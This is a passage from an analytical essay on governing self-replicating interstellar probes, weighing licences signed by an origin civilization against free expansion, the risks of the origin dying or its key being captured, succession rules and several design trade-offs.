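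It also assumes that nobody can destroy a settlement from far away without spending enormous resources, which is much less certain. Hanson thinks such weapons might be within an attacker's means, though using them would not let the attacker acquire anything. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone expects destruction to beat defence at the limits of technology, and points out that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. A commenter on the post replies that most galactic-scale disasters either could be stopped by defenders, as with hostile self-replicating probes, or depend on shaky assumptions about physics. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Daniel Deudney's warning that beam weapons might strike across the inner solar system about as fast as missiles cross the Earth. Over greater distances,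 beams would take longer to arrive. The post notes that a delayed beam might still be effective if it reached its target, but nobody in the discussion establishes whether an interstellar beam weapon is feasible.

If conquest is worth the effort, the first division of the stars will not last. Strong settlements could absorb weak ones, perhaps until one ruled everything within reach, which would be a different lock-in. If stars are easy to wreck but hard to conquer, settlers would keep theirs only while nobody wanted to wreck them. They might hide or threaten to retaliate, and a ruined star would go to whoever resettled it. In both cases the first division would be less permanent than MacAskill's argument implies, but free expansion would also be more violent.

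### How a race selects the settlers

Competition for unclaimed stars could decide which values spread, even without any fighting. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race in which nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Settlers have different preferences and pass them on, and the race continues for many generations.

In the model, a colony grows for s years and then launches seeds, craft that can each found another colony x light-years away. If the colony has gathered resources R, each seed costs C and one seed in A survives the flight, the colony founds on average

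G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. With seeds flying at speed v, the frontier moves x light-years every s + x/v years.

Selection then works as follows:

1. Some colonies at the frontier can found more than one new colony each, so G is above 1 and they have something to spare.
2. A few of them use the surplus to launch earlier or aim further. They found fewer colonies, but these are further ahead and reach the next empty stars first.
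3. Their descendants inherit the habit and take over the leading edge, until some of them find a way to go faster still.
4. The process ends when G has fallen to 1. Of all the seeds a colony launches, only one on average succeeds, and a colony that spends anything on other purposes drops back.

Some illustrative numbers show how strict this is. Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every 10 years. Each hop is 100 light-years at half the speed of light, and half the remaining seeds fail in every 10 light-years of flight. The colony must launch 1,024 seeds for one to survive on average, so it grows for 100 years before a flight of 200 years. A second lineage spends half its resources on music and comfort, so it needs 10 more years at each stop to build the same number of seeds. The first lineage crosses 10,000 light-years in 30,000 years. The second takes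 31,000, so its rivals reach the stars at that distance 1,000 years before it does.

Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting societies. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. It could even meet the definition of value lock-in, because all powerful actors might end up with the same narrow aim even though no authority imposed it.

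Hanson does not claim that this will happen, but in the later chapter he gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. Sandberg doubts that expansion would waste much. Probes that cross great distances in a few long flights go through few generations, so selection has little chance to change them, and reaching top speed takes a very small share of the energy within reach. He expects using a lot of resources to make sense only if the route is so dangerous that most probes fail, or if rivals already at the speed limit send extra probes to improve their chances of winning.

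Sandberg nevertheless warns that distance makes coordination impossible to enforce, and that settlers could then waste a great deal if they had left with bad rules or none. He cites earlier work on the advantages of waiting and says that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. An early race would then be a disaster even if most of the matter in the Galaxy survived it.

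### The price of carrying better values

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, responded to Hanson's model in 2012. He imagined two civilizations that start expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would lose almost nothing, because they could expand as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating good lives.

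Every probe already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data. Instructions to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to that store, and since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, they might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. These figures are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light-years behind.

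Shulman gave three further reasons. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so a tiny handicap has limited time to grow. Digital error correction makes mutation far rarer than in living things. And burning resources for speed is most useful early on, when there are many empty stars to claim, so the Eudaimonians could stop as the universe filled up.

In the earlier example, the music-lovers fell behind because they spent half their wealth at every stop. If they had postponed the music, they would have kept up. Hanson's 2008 chapter partly supports this conclusion. He writes that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources at stars far behind the frontier. If invasion is not worthwhile, the settlers who stay behind at those stars determine what the region becomes. Selection acts on them only weakly, so their values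 could be almost anything.

The reply shows that probes can carry good values with little disadvantage, but someone has to build those values in, and the values have to survive. The Eudaimonians must behave like Locusts for billions of years and then stop. Error correction can preserve the instruction to stop, but it cannot guarantee that minds that have learned and changed along the way will obey it. If the Locusts start on equal terms, they still get about half of everything.

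### One authority or many

The key-holders can turn a licensed expansion into a free one at any time by signing permission for every probe to copy itself anywhere, forever. Nobody can turn a free expansion back into a licensed one, so founders who are unsure which is better have a reason to start with licences and decide later.

That option is worth little if the people who hold it will never use it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that any authority has a 1 per cent chance per century of becoming permanently closed to argument. After 6,900 years, there is about a 50 per cent chance that this has happened to a single signer, whose decision applies to every licensed copy. If 1,000 independent settlements face the same risk, about half will still be open to argument by then.

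Nobody can call back settlements founded without licences, but each settlement can still change its own values. The settlements cannot repair one another's mistakes, whereas a signer can correct a mistake in every later copy. Licences are therefore better for errors that the signer is likely to notice and admit, and free expansion is better if the signer is the most likely source of error.

### Does variety protect against a moral mistake?

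Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the founders' moral outlook contains a terrible mistake, such as treating conscious machines as tools. The founders can give all 1,000 settlements that outlook, or let each settlement develop its own, with a 20 per cent chance of making a terrible mistake.

| | One outlook for all | 1,000 independent outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of settlements that go wrong | 20% | 20% |
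| Chance that all go wrong | 20% | Practically zero |
| Chance that none goes wrong | 80% | Practically zero |

The average is the same, so someone who simply adds up good and bad lives has no reason here to prefer either. Someone who most wants to avoid losing everything should choose variety. But variety is the worse choice for someone who thinks some things must never happen anywhere, because it makes them almost certain to happen somewhere. If each of 10,000 settlements had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever running a world of tortured minds, the chance that none of them ever did would be about 1 in 22,000.

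Variety could also improve the average. Settlements might learn from a neighbour that had discovered the mistake, and people raised under different rules might see mistakes that the founders could not. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new minds trained without too much pressure to share the prevailing views. Scattering also protects against physical disasters. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that probes flying apart at close to light speed could guarantee that some civilization survives whatever happens. This works only because space is expanding. Otherwise, a disaster spreading at light speed would eventually catch any slower probe. The expansion would also put the survivors beyond anyone's help or correction.

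The case for variety depends on the settlements being independent. If one society launches all the probes in the same decade, they may all carry the same unnoticed mistake, and scattering them would spread it while leaving no one able to correct it in every settlement. The case against variety is weaker if societies that think carefully tend to reach similar moral conclusions, which *AGI and Lock-in* describes as possible, because most settlements might then abandon the worst practices without being forced.

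Terrible settlements could also endanger the good ones. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, is more hopeful. It accepts that plans for space should consider the risk of vast suffering, but argues that his Hobbesian picture of the future is largely flawed and that such warnings could delay or prevent human flourishing.

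Neither side is entirely right. A universal ban limited to the worst acts would keep most of the benefits of variety. But a licence could impose such a ban only on settlements that still needed the signer's permission.

### Rivals who need no permission

A licence binds only those who adopt it. In the earlier example with stars 10 light-years apart, unlicensed probes spread 1,000 light-years in 10,000 years. Probes that must get permission from home before every copy spread about 270 light-years in that time, which gives them 2 per cent of the volume the unlicensed probes cover. If defenders can hold what they settle, the licensed civilization can never take the rest.

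Much smaller delays also matter, because a frontier that moves at 79 per cent of its rival's speed encloses only half as much space. Sandberg finds that when two technologically mature groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins by sending the same probes faster. But his calculations also show how a group could lose that advantage. One group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to go directly, but it arrives in 214 by first gathering resources from nearby stars. A signer who kept refusing nearby settlements would give rivals the same chance to arrive first.

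The rule need not slow expansion. A verifier and a set of pre-issued licences might add as little to a probe as Shulman's instructions do, and broadcast licences can arrive when the probes do. Launchers lose territory when their probes have to wait for an answer or are refused a licence. If there are several launchers and no agreement, each therefore has a reason to sign everything in advance. The probes would still reject altered blueprints, but nobody could later stop a flawed design or a dangerous settlement. The rival problem then defeats the scheme, because the ability to stop these was the main reason for having a living signer.

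Competition would not arise if only one party could launch probes. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owned a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors capturing much of the Sun's light, would control the future, because no economy on Earth could compete. That owner could outspend any rival but might still have rivals. By Sandberg's formulas, launching a 30-gram payload at 87 per cent of light speed, with an ideal engine for slowing down, would take about 10^16 joules, or roughly four months' output of a large power station. If a self-replicating probe could be that small, a modest state could launch one, and the swarm's owner would have to prevent the launch or overtake the probe.

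An enforced treaty would also remove the problem. MacAskill describes one in which two countries verify that all their military and police AI systems are built to uphold the agreement. To do this, people would need to understand the inner workings of AI systems far better than they do now. A licence treaty would have to cover every state able to launch probes, and inspectors would have to check each probe before it left. Punishing violators afterwards would not be enough, because the first unlicensed probe might be impossible to catch.

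Assadi's possible escapes from competition include world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Either of the first two would keep the licence viable. The third would let a licensed civilization keep the stars it had, but it could never take those that a faster rival reached first.

No treaty made on Earth would bind aliens, and MacAskill thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that they would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. Refusing forever is therefore risky even for a sole launcher. But Hanson estimates that it will be roughly a billion years before any meeting with aliens, which would leave time for the slow request rule, since it needs about 250 million years to cover 50,000 light-years.

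## What happens to the expansion if the origin dies?

A civilization with a billion years can wait for replies, but someone must still be at the origin to send them. The designers therefore have to decide before launch what probes do when no reply comes. Under a fail-closed rule, probes stop copying, whereas a fail-open rule lets them copy without a licence after a long enough silence.

### Where the frontier stops

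A fail-closed expansion outlives the origin for a while, because licences already on their way keep arriving. Suppose the origin broadcasts licences until it dies, t years after launch. The frontier, moving at speed v, is then vt away. The last licence sets out at light speed, c, and catches the frontier in year T, when both have covered the same distance:

vT = c(T − t)

This gives T = t / (1 − v/c), so the frontier's final radius is

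R = vt / (1 − v/c).

For an origin that dies 10,000 years after launch, the results are as follows.

| Frontier speed, as a share of light speed | Radius when the origin dies | Final radius | Time from the death to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 light-years | 1,111 light-years | 1,111 years |
| 50% | 5,000 light-years | 10,000 light-years | 10,000 years |
| 90% | 9,000 light-years | 90,000 light-years | 90,000 years |

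Fast probes get much further because the origin has to send the licence for a distant star soon after the probes leave if it is to arrive with them. If the probes travel at 90 per cent of light speed, the origin has already sent the licences for most of the Galaxy by the time it dies.

If every copy needs its own reply, the expansion stops much sooner. In the earlier example, with stars 10 light-years apart and probes flying at a tenth of light speed, the frontier would stop at about 280 light-years if the origin died in year 10,000.

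Licences issued in advance let the probes expand further after the origin dies. If each frontier probe keeps enough spare licences for k more generations, and each hop covers h light-years, the final radius grows by kh. Ten spare generations at 10 light-years each would move the halt from 1,111 light-years to about 1,211. If every probe makes two copies and each licence names one probe, that reserve takes 2,046 licences per frontier probe, and a reserve for 100 generations would take more than 10^30. For longer reserves, licences would have to name stars instead of probes. If they named every star in the Galaxy, the expansion could continue after the origin died, but the origin would also have been unable to stop it while alive.

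### How long might the origin last?

If the origin has a constant risk μ per year of falling silent, its chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply this formula to our own species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. With an illustrative risk of one in 10,000 a year, the origin has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and an even chance of lasting about 6,900. If it fell silent after 6,900 years, its last signal would catch up with a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed 770 light-years out, and the probes would be stranded there. Probes at that speed need 500,000 years to cover 50,000 light-years, and the chance that the origin lasts that long is e^−50, or about 1 in 5 × 10^21. If the origin broadcasts its licences, it can die 50,000 years earlier, because the last signal takes that long to arrive, but this raises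 the chance only to e^−45.

Somebody might defend a figure higher or lower than one in 10,000. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, from which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000. This method can't set a limit for dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes 20 per cent per century as a round figure for pessimistic estimates of existential risk. If an origin had that chance of falling silent each century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in five billion.

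The origin could stop sending signed licences without going extinct. Its key-holders might lose the key, give up the programme or fight a war that wrecks the transmitters. Machines could also keep signing licences after their makers had died.

The assumption that the risk is constant may matter more than the size of the risk. Economists commonly make this assumption when they discount the future at a fixed annual rate to allow for extinction, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes. But the risk might fall as a civilization matures, as in the "time of perils" hypothesis that Thorstad examines, where it is high now and becomes low later. Even if the risk is constant, nobody knows its value, and *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that this uncertainty alone makes things that have lasted a long time likely to last longer.

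| Illustrative assumption about the yearly risk | Chance of lasting 500,000 years |
|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |
| Constant at 1 in 87,000 | 0.3% |
| Constant at 1 in 870,000 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 at first, halving every 1,000 years | 87% |
| Constant, but with a 90% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |

In the last row, nearly all of the origin's chance of surviving comes from the possibility that it is the safe kind. Someone who started with those odds and saw the origin survive for 50,000 years should be about 94 per cent sure that it is the safe kind.

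An origin's age can also be a poor guide to how much longer it will last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out what follows if a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. If expected remaining life equals age, a 10,000-year-old origin has a 1 in 2,500 chance of reaching 500,000 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such rules ignore what is known about the thing itself. Death rates are low among young people and high among old people, so a woman of ninety should not expect another ninety years.

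The risk could also rise over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which any one of many members could permanently silence it. If the median lifetime is 600 years when the number of such members is fixed, it falls to about 190 years when that number grows by 1 per cent a year.

A fail-closed rule with no successor is therefore a bet on a number that nobody can estimate to within twenty orders of magnitude.

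### When repairs need a licence

If the origin dies, the effect on existing settlements depends on what the verifier counts as a copy. Designers who want to block other kinds of replicator may require its approval for everything a factory makes. If that includes replacements for worn-out machines, existing settlements will also die out after the origin goes silent.

A settlement 1,000 light-years from the origin receives its last licence 1,000 years after the origin dies. If its machines last 500 years, they fail about 1,500 years after the origin's death. The shutdown spreads outward at light speed, so with a frontier at 1,111 light-years, every settlement has stopped within about 1,600 years of the origin's death, and any inhabitants who needed the machines are dead.

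Exempting repairs creates a loophole, because a factory that can replace every part of a probe can also make a full set of parts and assemble a second probe. The verifier could require an old part for each new one, but then a settlement could never replace machinery lost in accidents. If accidents destroyed 1 per cent of its remaining machinery beyond recovery each century, only 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 years.

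A cap on the number of machines at each star works better. The settlement could build anything on an approved list as long as the total stayed below the cap. The verifier would have to count machines, and engineers might find ways to make it miscount, but the settlement could survive indefinitely without another signature. The approved list would have to include new verifiers, because the factory would shut down when its verifier wore out.

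### The insurance that dispersal was supposed to provide

One of the main reasons for settling other stars is that the settlements could survive a disaster at home. *Space settlement and the time of perils* defends this reasoning against Thorstad, who doubts that settlement would lower the risk enough. If repairs need a licence from the origin, a fail-closed rule removes this protection entirely, because every settlement then depends on the place whose loss it was meant to survive.

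Even with repairs exempt, much of the protection goes. A scattered civilization lasts because survivors can resettle stars where others have died, and under a halt they cannot build the probes to do it. Suppose the origin leaves 1,000 settlements, each with its own risk of one in 10,000 a year. If nobody can replace the losses, the last of them dies on average after

10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) ≈ 75,000 years.

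A million settlements would last only about 144,000 years, because each extra settlement adds less time than the one before. If the survivors could resettle stars faster than they lost them, the civilization might last as long as there were stars to live around.

A stationary frontier also cannot outrun a disaster. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* concluded that if a disaster spread at light speed, civilization might survive only as a thin shell, always moving outward ahead of the damage. A fail-closed rule would stop that shell as soon as licences from the dead origin ran out.

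### Closed or open?

A fail-closed rule also makes the origin a single target. One attack that destroys the signing office can stop an expansion across thousands of stars, and anyone who can credibly threaten such an attack has leverage over everyone who wants the expansion to continue. Opponents of expansion would have a motive to attack, and so would a rival with unlicensed probes, who would gain the stars left empty.

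A fail-closed rule at least gives settlements that want to grow a reason to protect the origin, whereas a fail-open rule gives them a reason to silence it. They don't need to attack it, because the verifier receives the origin's signal only through an aerial that the settlement maintains, and a disconnected aerial produces the same silence as a dead origin. If probes may replicate without a licence after 1,000 years of silence, a settlement can disconnect the aerial and wait. It gets no new licences in the meantime, but the rule then does little more than delay unlicensed replication by 1,000 years.

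Honest mistakes would be just as hard to undo. A dark age that interrupted the broadcasts for 1,100 years would free every probe, and nobody could call them back when transmission resumed.

Designers might require better evidence than silence, such as a signed announcement that the origin is about to die, but the origin may not have time to send one. If the verifier accepts a death notice from another sender, anyone who can impersonate that sender can free the probes. Someone could also hide a real death by replaying old signals from the origin, unless each signal included a date and serial number covered by the signature.

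Barlow's plan combines the two rules. The colonies nearest Earth stop when they hear nothing, and the others continue. This limits the damage from a lost message, but the colonies that are free to continue are the hardest to call back.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Governments have faced a small version of this problem with nuclear weapons. Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters of instructions by hand, one for the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. A commander may open the letter only if an attack on Britain has killed both the prime minister and the person appointed to decide in the prime minister's place, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026).

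Nobody outside the process knows what any letter says. According to Forces News, a letter probably orders the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to join the American or Australian forces. The Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held no record of the options (tompashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held in MOD documents*). It also said that nobody keeps the letters once they are replaced.

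Rear Admiral John Gower, who was responsible for policy on these command systems at the ministry, explains the letters' purpose in *United Kingdom: Nuclear Weapon Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by destroying the government and its communications in one blow. The letters, whatever they say, mean the enemy cannot rule out that the dead prime minister ordered a strike. A reserve licence could protect the origin in the same way, because an attacker who knew that copying might continue anyway would have less to gain from destroying the origin.

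The letters also show how much such orders demand of the people who receive them. Gower notes that British missiles have no permissive action links, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. The safeguards are the crew and a long series of checks before the commander may open the letter. In 1983, the procedure for the older Polaris submarines treated four hours without any British naval transmissions as one sign that it might be time to open it. Four hours is far too short for a probe, because a fault at one relay might interrupt its signals for decades.

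Submarines return to port, where the navy can replace the letter after every change of prime minister. New orders for a settlement 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, so its sealed instructions would always reflect the wishes of people long dead. A commander may also decide that the orders no longer make sense, whereas a verifier applies whatever condition its designers wrote.

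### Who takes over?

The simplest succession rule is a date on which the licence requirement ends, for example 100,000 years after launch. Nobody has to judge whether the origin is dead, and killing it would not bring the date forward. If the origin has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, it has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting until then, so the expansion would probably halt for most of the period and then resume, instead of stopping permanently.

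But the requirement would also end on that date if the origin were alive and had just discovered a dangerous flaw. A settlement might also set its verifier's clock forward. If the origin could postpone the date by signing an extension, the requirement would lapse whenever the origin went silent, and the rule would be fail-open again.

As a more limited concession, the origin could sign a fixed number of sealed reserve licences in advance, valid only at named stars and only after a long silence from the origin. If it named only stars that probes had already settled, the surviving probes could resettle those lost to disaster but could not expand further. This would keep much of the protection against such losses while giving anyone who wanted to expand little reason to silence the origin.

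One settlement's loss of contact with the origin should not be enough to unlock the reserve licences. The origin could encrypt the licences and divide the decryption key among ten settlements, so that any six could unlock them. Anyone trying to fake the origin's death would then have to deceive or corrupt six settlements. The settlements would spend decades or centuries exchanging messages, but that delay is acceptable because the expansion would already have halted.

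The origin could also pass its power to sign licences on to older settlements. These do not exist at launch, so the first probes cannot carry their public keys. Before it died, the origin would have to sign a certificate naming each heir, and the verifiers would need a rule for accepting it. Probes at the frontier would reject licences signed by the heirs until the certificate reached them.

Sharing signing authority among several centres could make the system last much longer. Suppose five centres at different stars each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any century, or about one in 10,000 a year, and the survivors replace lost centres by the end of the century. If any three can sign and appoint replacements, the system fails only when three or more are lost in the same century. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 per century, so the system has about a 95 per cent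 chance of lasting 500,000 years. A lone origin with the same yearly risk has a chance of e^−50 of lasting that long.

This assumes that the centres fail independently. The oldest settlements are also the closest to home, so one war might reach them all, and a design flaw could affect every centre at once. If the heirs receive their power only when the origin stops transmitting, they gain from its death. Giving them a part in signing licences while the origin is alive leaves them less to gain.

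### An origin that is captured and still signing

All of these rules take effect only when the origin goes silent, so they don't protect against an origin that has been captured and is still transmitting. Whoever seizes the signing key can keep sending licences, and every one will pass inspection. The same is true if the key-holders gradually become corrupt, without a coup that anyone could notice.

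Capture of the origin could be worse than its death. A halted expansion leaves the remaining stars empty, and somebody may still use them well. A captor can attach conditions to new copies and so fill those stars with settlements founded on its own terms.

A captor could also abuse the succession rules by signing a certificate that made its allies the heirs. News of the coup would travel at the same speed as the certificate, so a distant settlement might receive both on the same day. Even if the inhabitants believed the news, their verifier would act on the certificate, because only the certificate would have a valid signature.

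Key-holders who saw a coup coming could destroy the key before it was captured, which would have the same effect on the expansion as the origin's death. They would be more willing to do this if trustworthy heirs could take over than if it would stop the expansion for good. Good succession rules therefore also help prevent capture, provided the key-holders act in time.

### How bad would a halt be?

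If the frontier stopped at 1,111 light-years, people and machines from the origin would have reached about 0.05 per cent of the Galaxy's disc. If it stopped at 10,000 light-years, they would have reached about 4 per cent. Whether stopping at either distance would be a catastrophe depends on what makes the future valuable.

The best-known case for counting a stalled expansion as a loss comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimates that each second's delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10^29 human lives if computers there could simulate human minds, or more than 10^13 if only biological people count. But he concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

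Bostrom defines an existential risk as anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent halt at 1,111 light-years clearly fits this definition. On his view, the years a licensed probe spends waiting matter little compared with even a small increase in the chance that expansion ends for good. The phrase "astronomical waste" now usually refers to failed or flawed expansion rather than delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

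Bostrom's conclusion requires that a large part of what matters keeps adding up as the number of good lives grows, which one can believe without being a utilitarian. It also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think present lives are worth living, and an advanced civilization could probably do better. This may not reassure someone who gives priority to preventing suffering. If even a few settlements in a million would hold minds in torment, stopping the expansion would prevent immense misery, which on some views no number of happy lives elsewhere could outweigh. A halt is less attractive on those views if crueller rivals would settle the empty star systems instead, or if the settlements would have rescued others from suffering.

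People who see no value in creating new people also have less reason to regret that stars stay unsettled. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, he argues, if nobody alive today could live long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each present life, a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. But he thinks the chance that some of us will live that long is too large to ignore. A long-lived settler cut off at one star might lose a great deal, though nobody knows whether a person with one star's resources would benefit much from a thousand.

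A halt that shuts down inhabited settlements is different because it harms people who already exist. Someone who thinks empty stars have no moral importance can still object strongly to a rule that lets people die because nobody is left to license a spare part.

The halt might also be less permanent than Bostrom's argument requires. Over tens of thousands of years, one of the stranded settlements may defeat its verifier and start expanding again. The descendants of those most willing to break the licensing rule would then settle the remaining stars.

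## When is the safety worth the power it creates, and which designs change the answer?

A licence lowers the chance of runaway replication, but it adds two dangers that an unlicensed expansion doesn't have. Somebody may capture the signing key, or the origin may die and leave the probes unable to copy themselves. The licence is worth having if

r > c × C + d × D.

Here r is the fall in the chance of a ruinous runaway, c is the added chance that someone captures the key, and d is the added chance that the origin's death halts the expansion. C and D are how bad capture and a halt would be, on a scale where 0 is a future that goes well and 1 is a ruinous runaway.

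### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licence cuts the chance of a ruinous runaway from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If a runaway counts as a loss of 1, that is a gain of 15 points. The licence also brings a 10 per cent chance of a captured key, with a loss of 0.9, and a 10 per cent chance of a dead origin, with a loss of 0.8. These add expected losses of 9 and 8 points. The total of 17 is more than the gain, so the founders should do without the licence.

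Now suppose they add a succession rule, so that older settlements can take over the signing. If this cuts the loss from a dead origin to 0.1, that danger adds 1 point to the total instead of 8. The total falls to 10, and the licence is worth having.

The first verdict is much less secure than the second. Adding the losses double-counts futures in which two disasters happen. If the disasters are independent and only the worst one counts, the expected loss is nearly the same with the plain licence (20.4 points) as without it (20 points), but it falls to 14.4 points with the succession rule.

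A succession rule may also make capture more likely, because more people can sign. In the simple calculation, the licence with succession stops being worthwhile once the chance of capture passes about 15.6 per cent.

The example also makes the licence look better than it should by comparing it with no safeguard. A signature fixed at launch stops altered blueprints and leaves no key to capture. If that alone cut the chance of a runaway to 12 per cent, it would gain 8 points, while the licence with succession gains only 5 after losses. A living signer would then be worth adding only if its losses were smaller than the further 7 points it gains by dealing with flaws and dangerous settlements that nobody foresaw at launch. They would be if the key-holders cut the chance of capture to 6 per cent, because the losses would then be 6.4 points.

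### What the numbers leave out

Founders would not know any of the five inputs. Suppose the licence with succession could cut the risk of a runaway by 1 to 19 points, and the chance of capture could be 1 to 30 per cent. The result then ranges from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 27, and any average over that range depends on how the founders weight each guess.

Comparing two versions of a licence is easier than judging licences in general, and founders could reasonably trust the result more, because some of the unknowns cancel. In the example, the succession rule saves 0.7 × d however much the licence reduces the risk of a runaway, so it is an improvement as long as it raises the chance of capture by less than about 0.78 × d.

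The test also doesn't account for who holds the power. A licence might show a net gain of 5 points while giving nine people at the origin a veto over every new settlement. Settlers could object to the veto even if it were never abused, because they would still need permission from people they could not vote out.

A similar complaint about fairness followed *AI 2040*, a July 2026 report by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligent AI until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the report's epilogue, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI shapes who permanently owns galaxies. The forum post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that this would be unjust even if everybody were rich by today's standards. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand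 times as long.

The post also warns that people who expect shares to freeze at a certain moment will take reckless risks to grab more beforehand. This matters for the test because the licence's terms affect the chance of capture. People will fight harder for the key before launch if it gives its holder more control.

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about what counts as ruin. Someone who thinks a civilization confined to a thousand stars has lost little might put the loss from a dead origin at 0.1 from the start, and would accept the licence without a succession rule. Someone most concerned about suffering might rate a captured key as far worse than a runaway, because a captor might fill the Galaxy with victims, while mindless probes would leave it empty. If that person put the loss from capture at 3, the expected loss from capture would be 30 points, and no succession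 rule could make the licence worthwhile.

### Six designs

The table assumes that the verifiers and any counters work. In the quota design, the founders sign a fixed number of licences for each settlement before launch and then destroy the key.

| Design | Does it stop runaway copying? | Signer's power after launch | Does expansion survive the origin's death? | Can anyone amend it? | How far does it slow expansion? |
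|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with open-ended conditions | Yes, including copies of a design found to be flawed | Very great: can decide what new settlements are like | Only with successors | Yes, the signer can | Little if broadcast, severely if each copy needs a reply |
| Licence limited to safety conditions | Yes, if the conditions cover the danger | Can refuse or delay copies, but not write laws | Only with successors | Only within the limits set at launch | As above |
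| Licence requirement that expires | Only until it expires | Ends on the expiry date | Yes, though it may halt until that date | Only until it expires | As above until expiry, then not at all |
| Pre-issued quota for each settlement | Caps the total, but cannot stop a flawed design early | None | Yes, until the quotas run out | No | Not at all until the quotas run out |
| Fixed generation limit | Eventually, but a limit high enough to cross the Galaxy is no useful cap | None | Yes, until the limit | No | Not at all until the limit |
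| No limit | No | None | Yes | Each settlement can change only its own rules | Not at all |

Limiting a licence to safety conditions makes capture less harmful, though perhaps not by much. A captor could no longer write a constitution for every new settlement, but could still halt the expansion or license only its friends. Suppose half of captors would halt the expansion, with a loss of 0.8, and half would favour their friends, with a loss of 0.4. The average loss is then 0.6 instead of 0.9. In the worked example, the expected losses from the licence fall from 17 points to 14, which makes it narrowly worth having even without a succession rule.

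However, it is hard to limit a signer to safety changes. A signer who can approve a safer blueprint can approve one that also contains a religion, and a verifier cannot check whether a change is really about safety. Someone other than the signer would have to agree to each new blueprint. A majority of nearby settlements could do this, but it would cause some delay.

An expiry date helps only if it is built into the verifier and every copy inherits it. If it is just a term of the licence, whoever captures the key can issue new licences without it. Even if the date is built in, a captor has until then to found settlements that will keep the captor's values afterwards.

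Quotas don't need a living signer, but someone has to decide who receives them. A licence that names a star is valuable property. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares tradable claims on space to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The post proposes banning people from selling their shares of space. Founders could do something similar by making each licence valid only for the settlement that first received it.

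### The case for bounded replication

Ivliev argues that the danger of uncontrolled replication supports controlled expansion rather than staying at home. He would let a civilization ban open-ended replication but still use bounded replication, probes that cannot replicate, or local manufacturing under strict constraints. In his sketch, each successful probe builds two or three others from local material, subject to local audits and termination conditions.

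Even if each probe makes only a few copies, the total can keep growing. Ivliev expects between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. If there were a billion and each then made two more, probes would outnumber the stars in the Galaxy within nine further generations. The limit has to come from the audits and from the launching civilization's authority to terminate each probe. Ivliev does not specify who would carry out the audits or how a distant probe would recognize a genuine order to stop, so his proposal leaves open the same question about power as the licence does.

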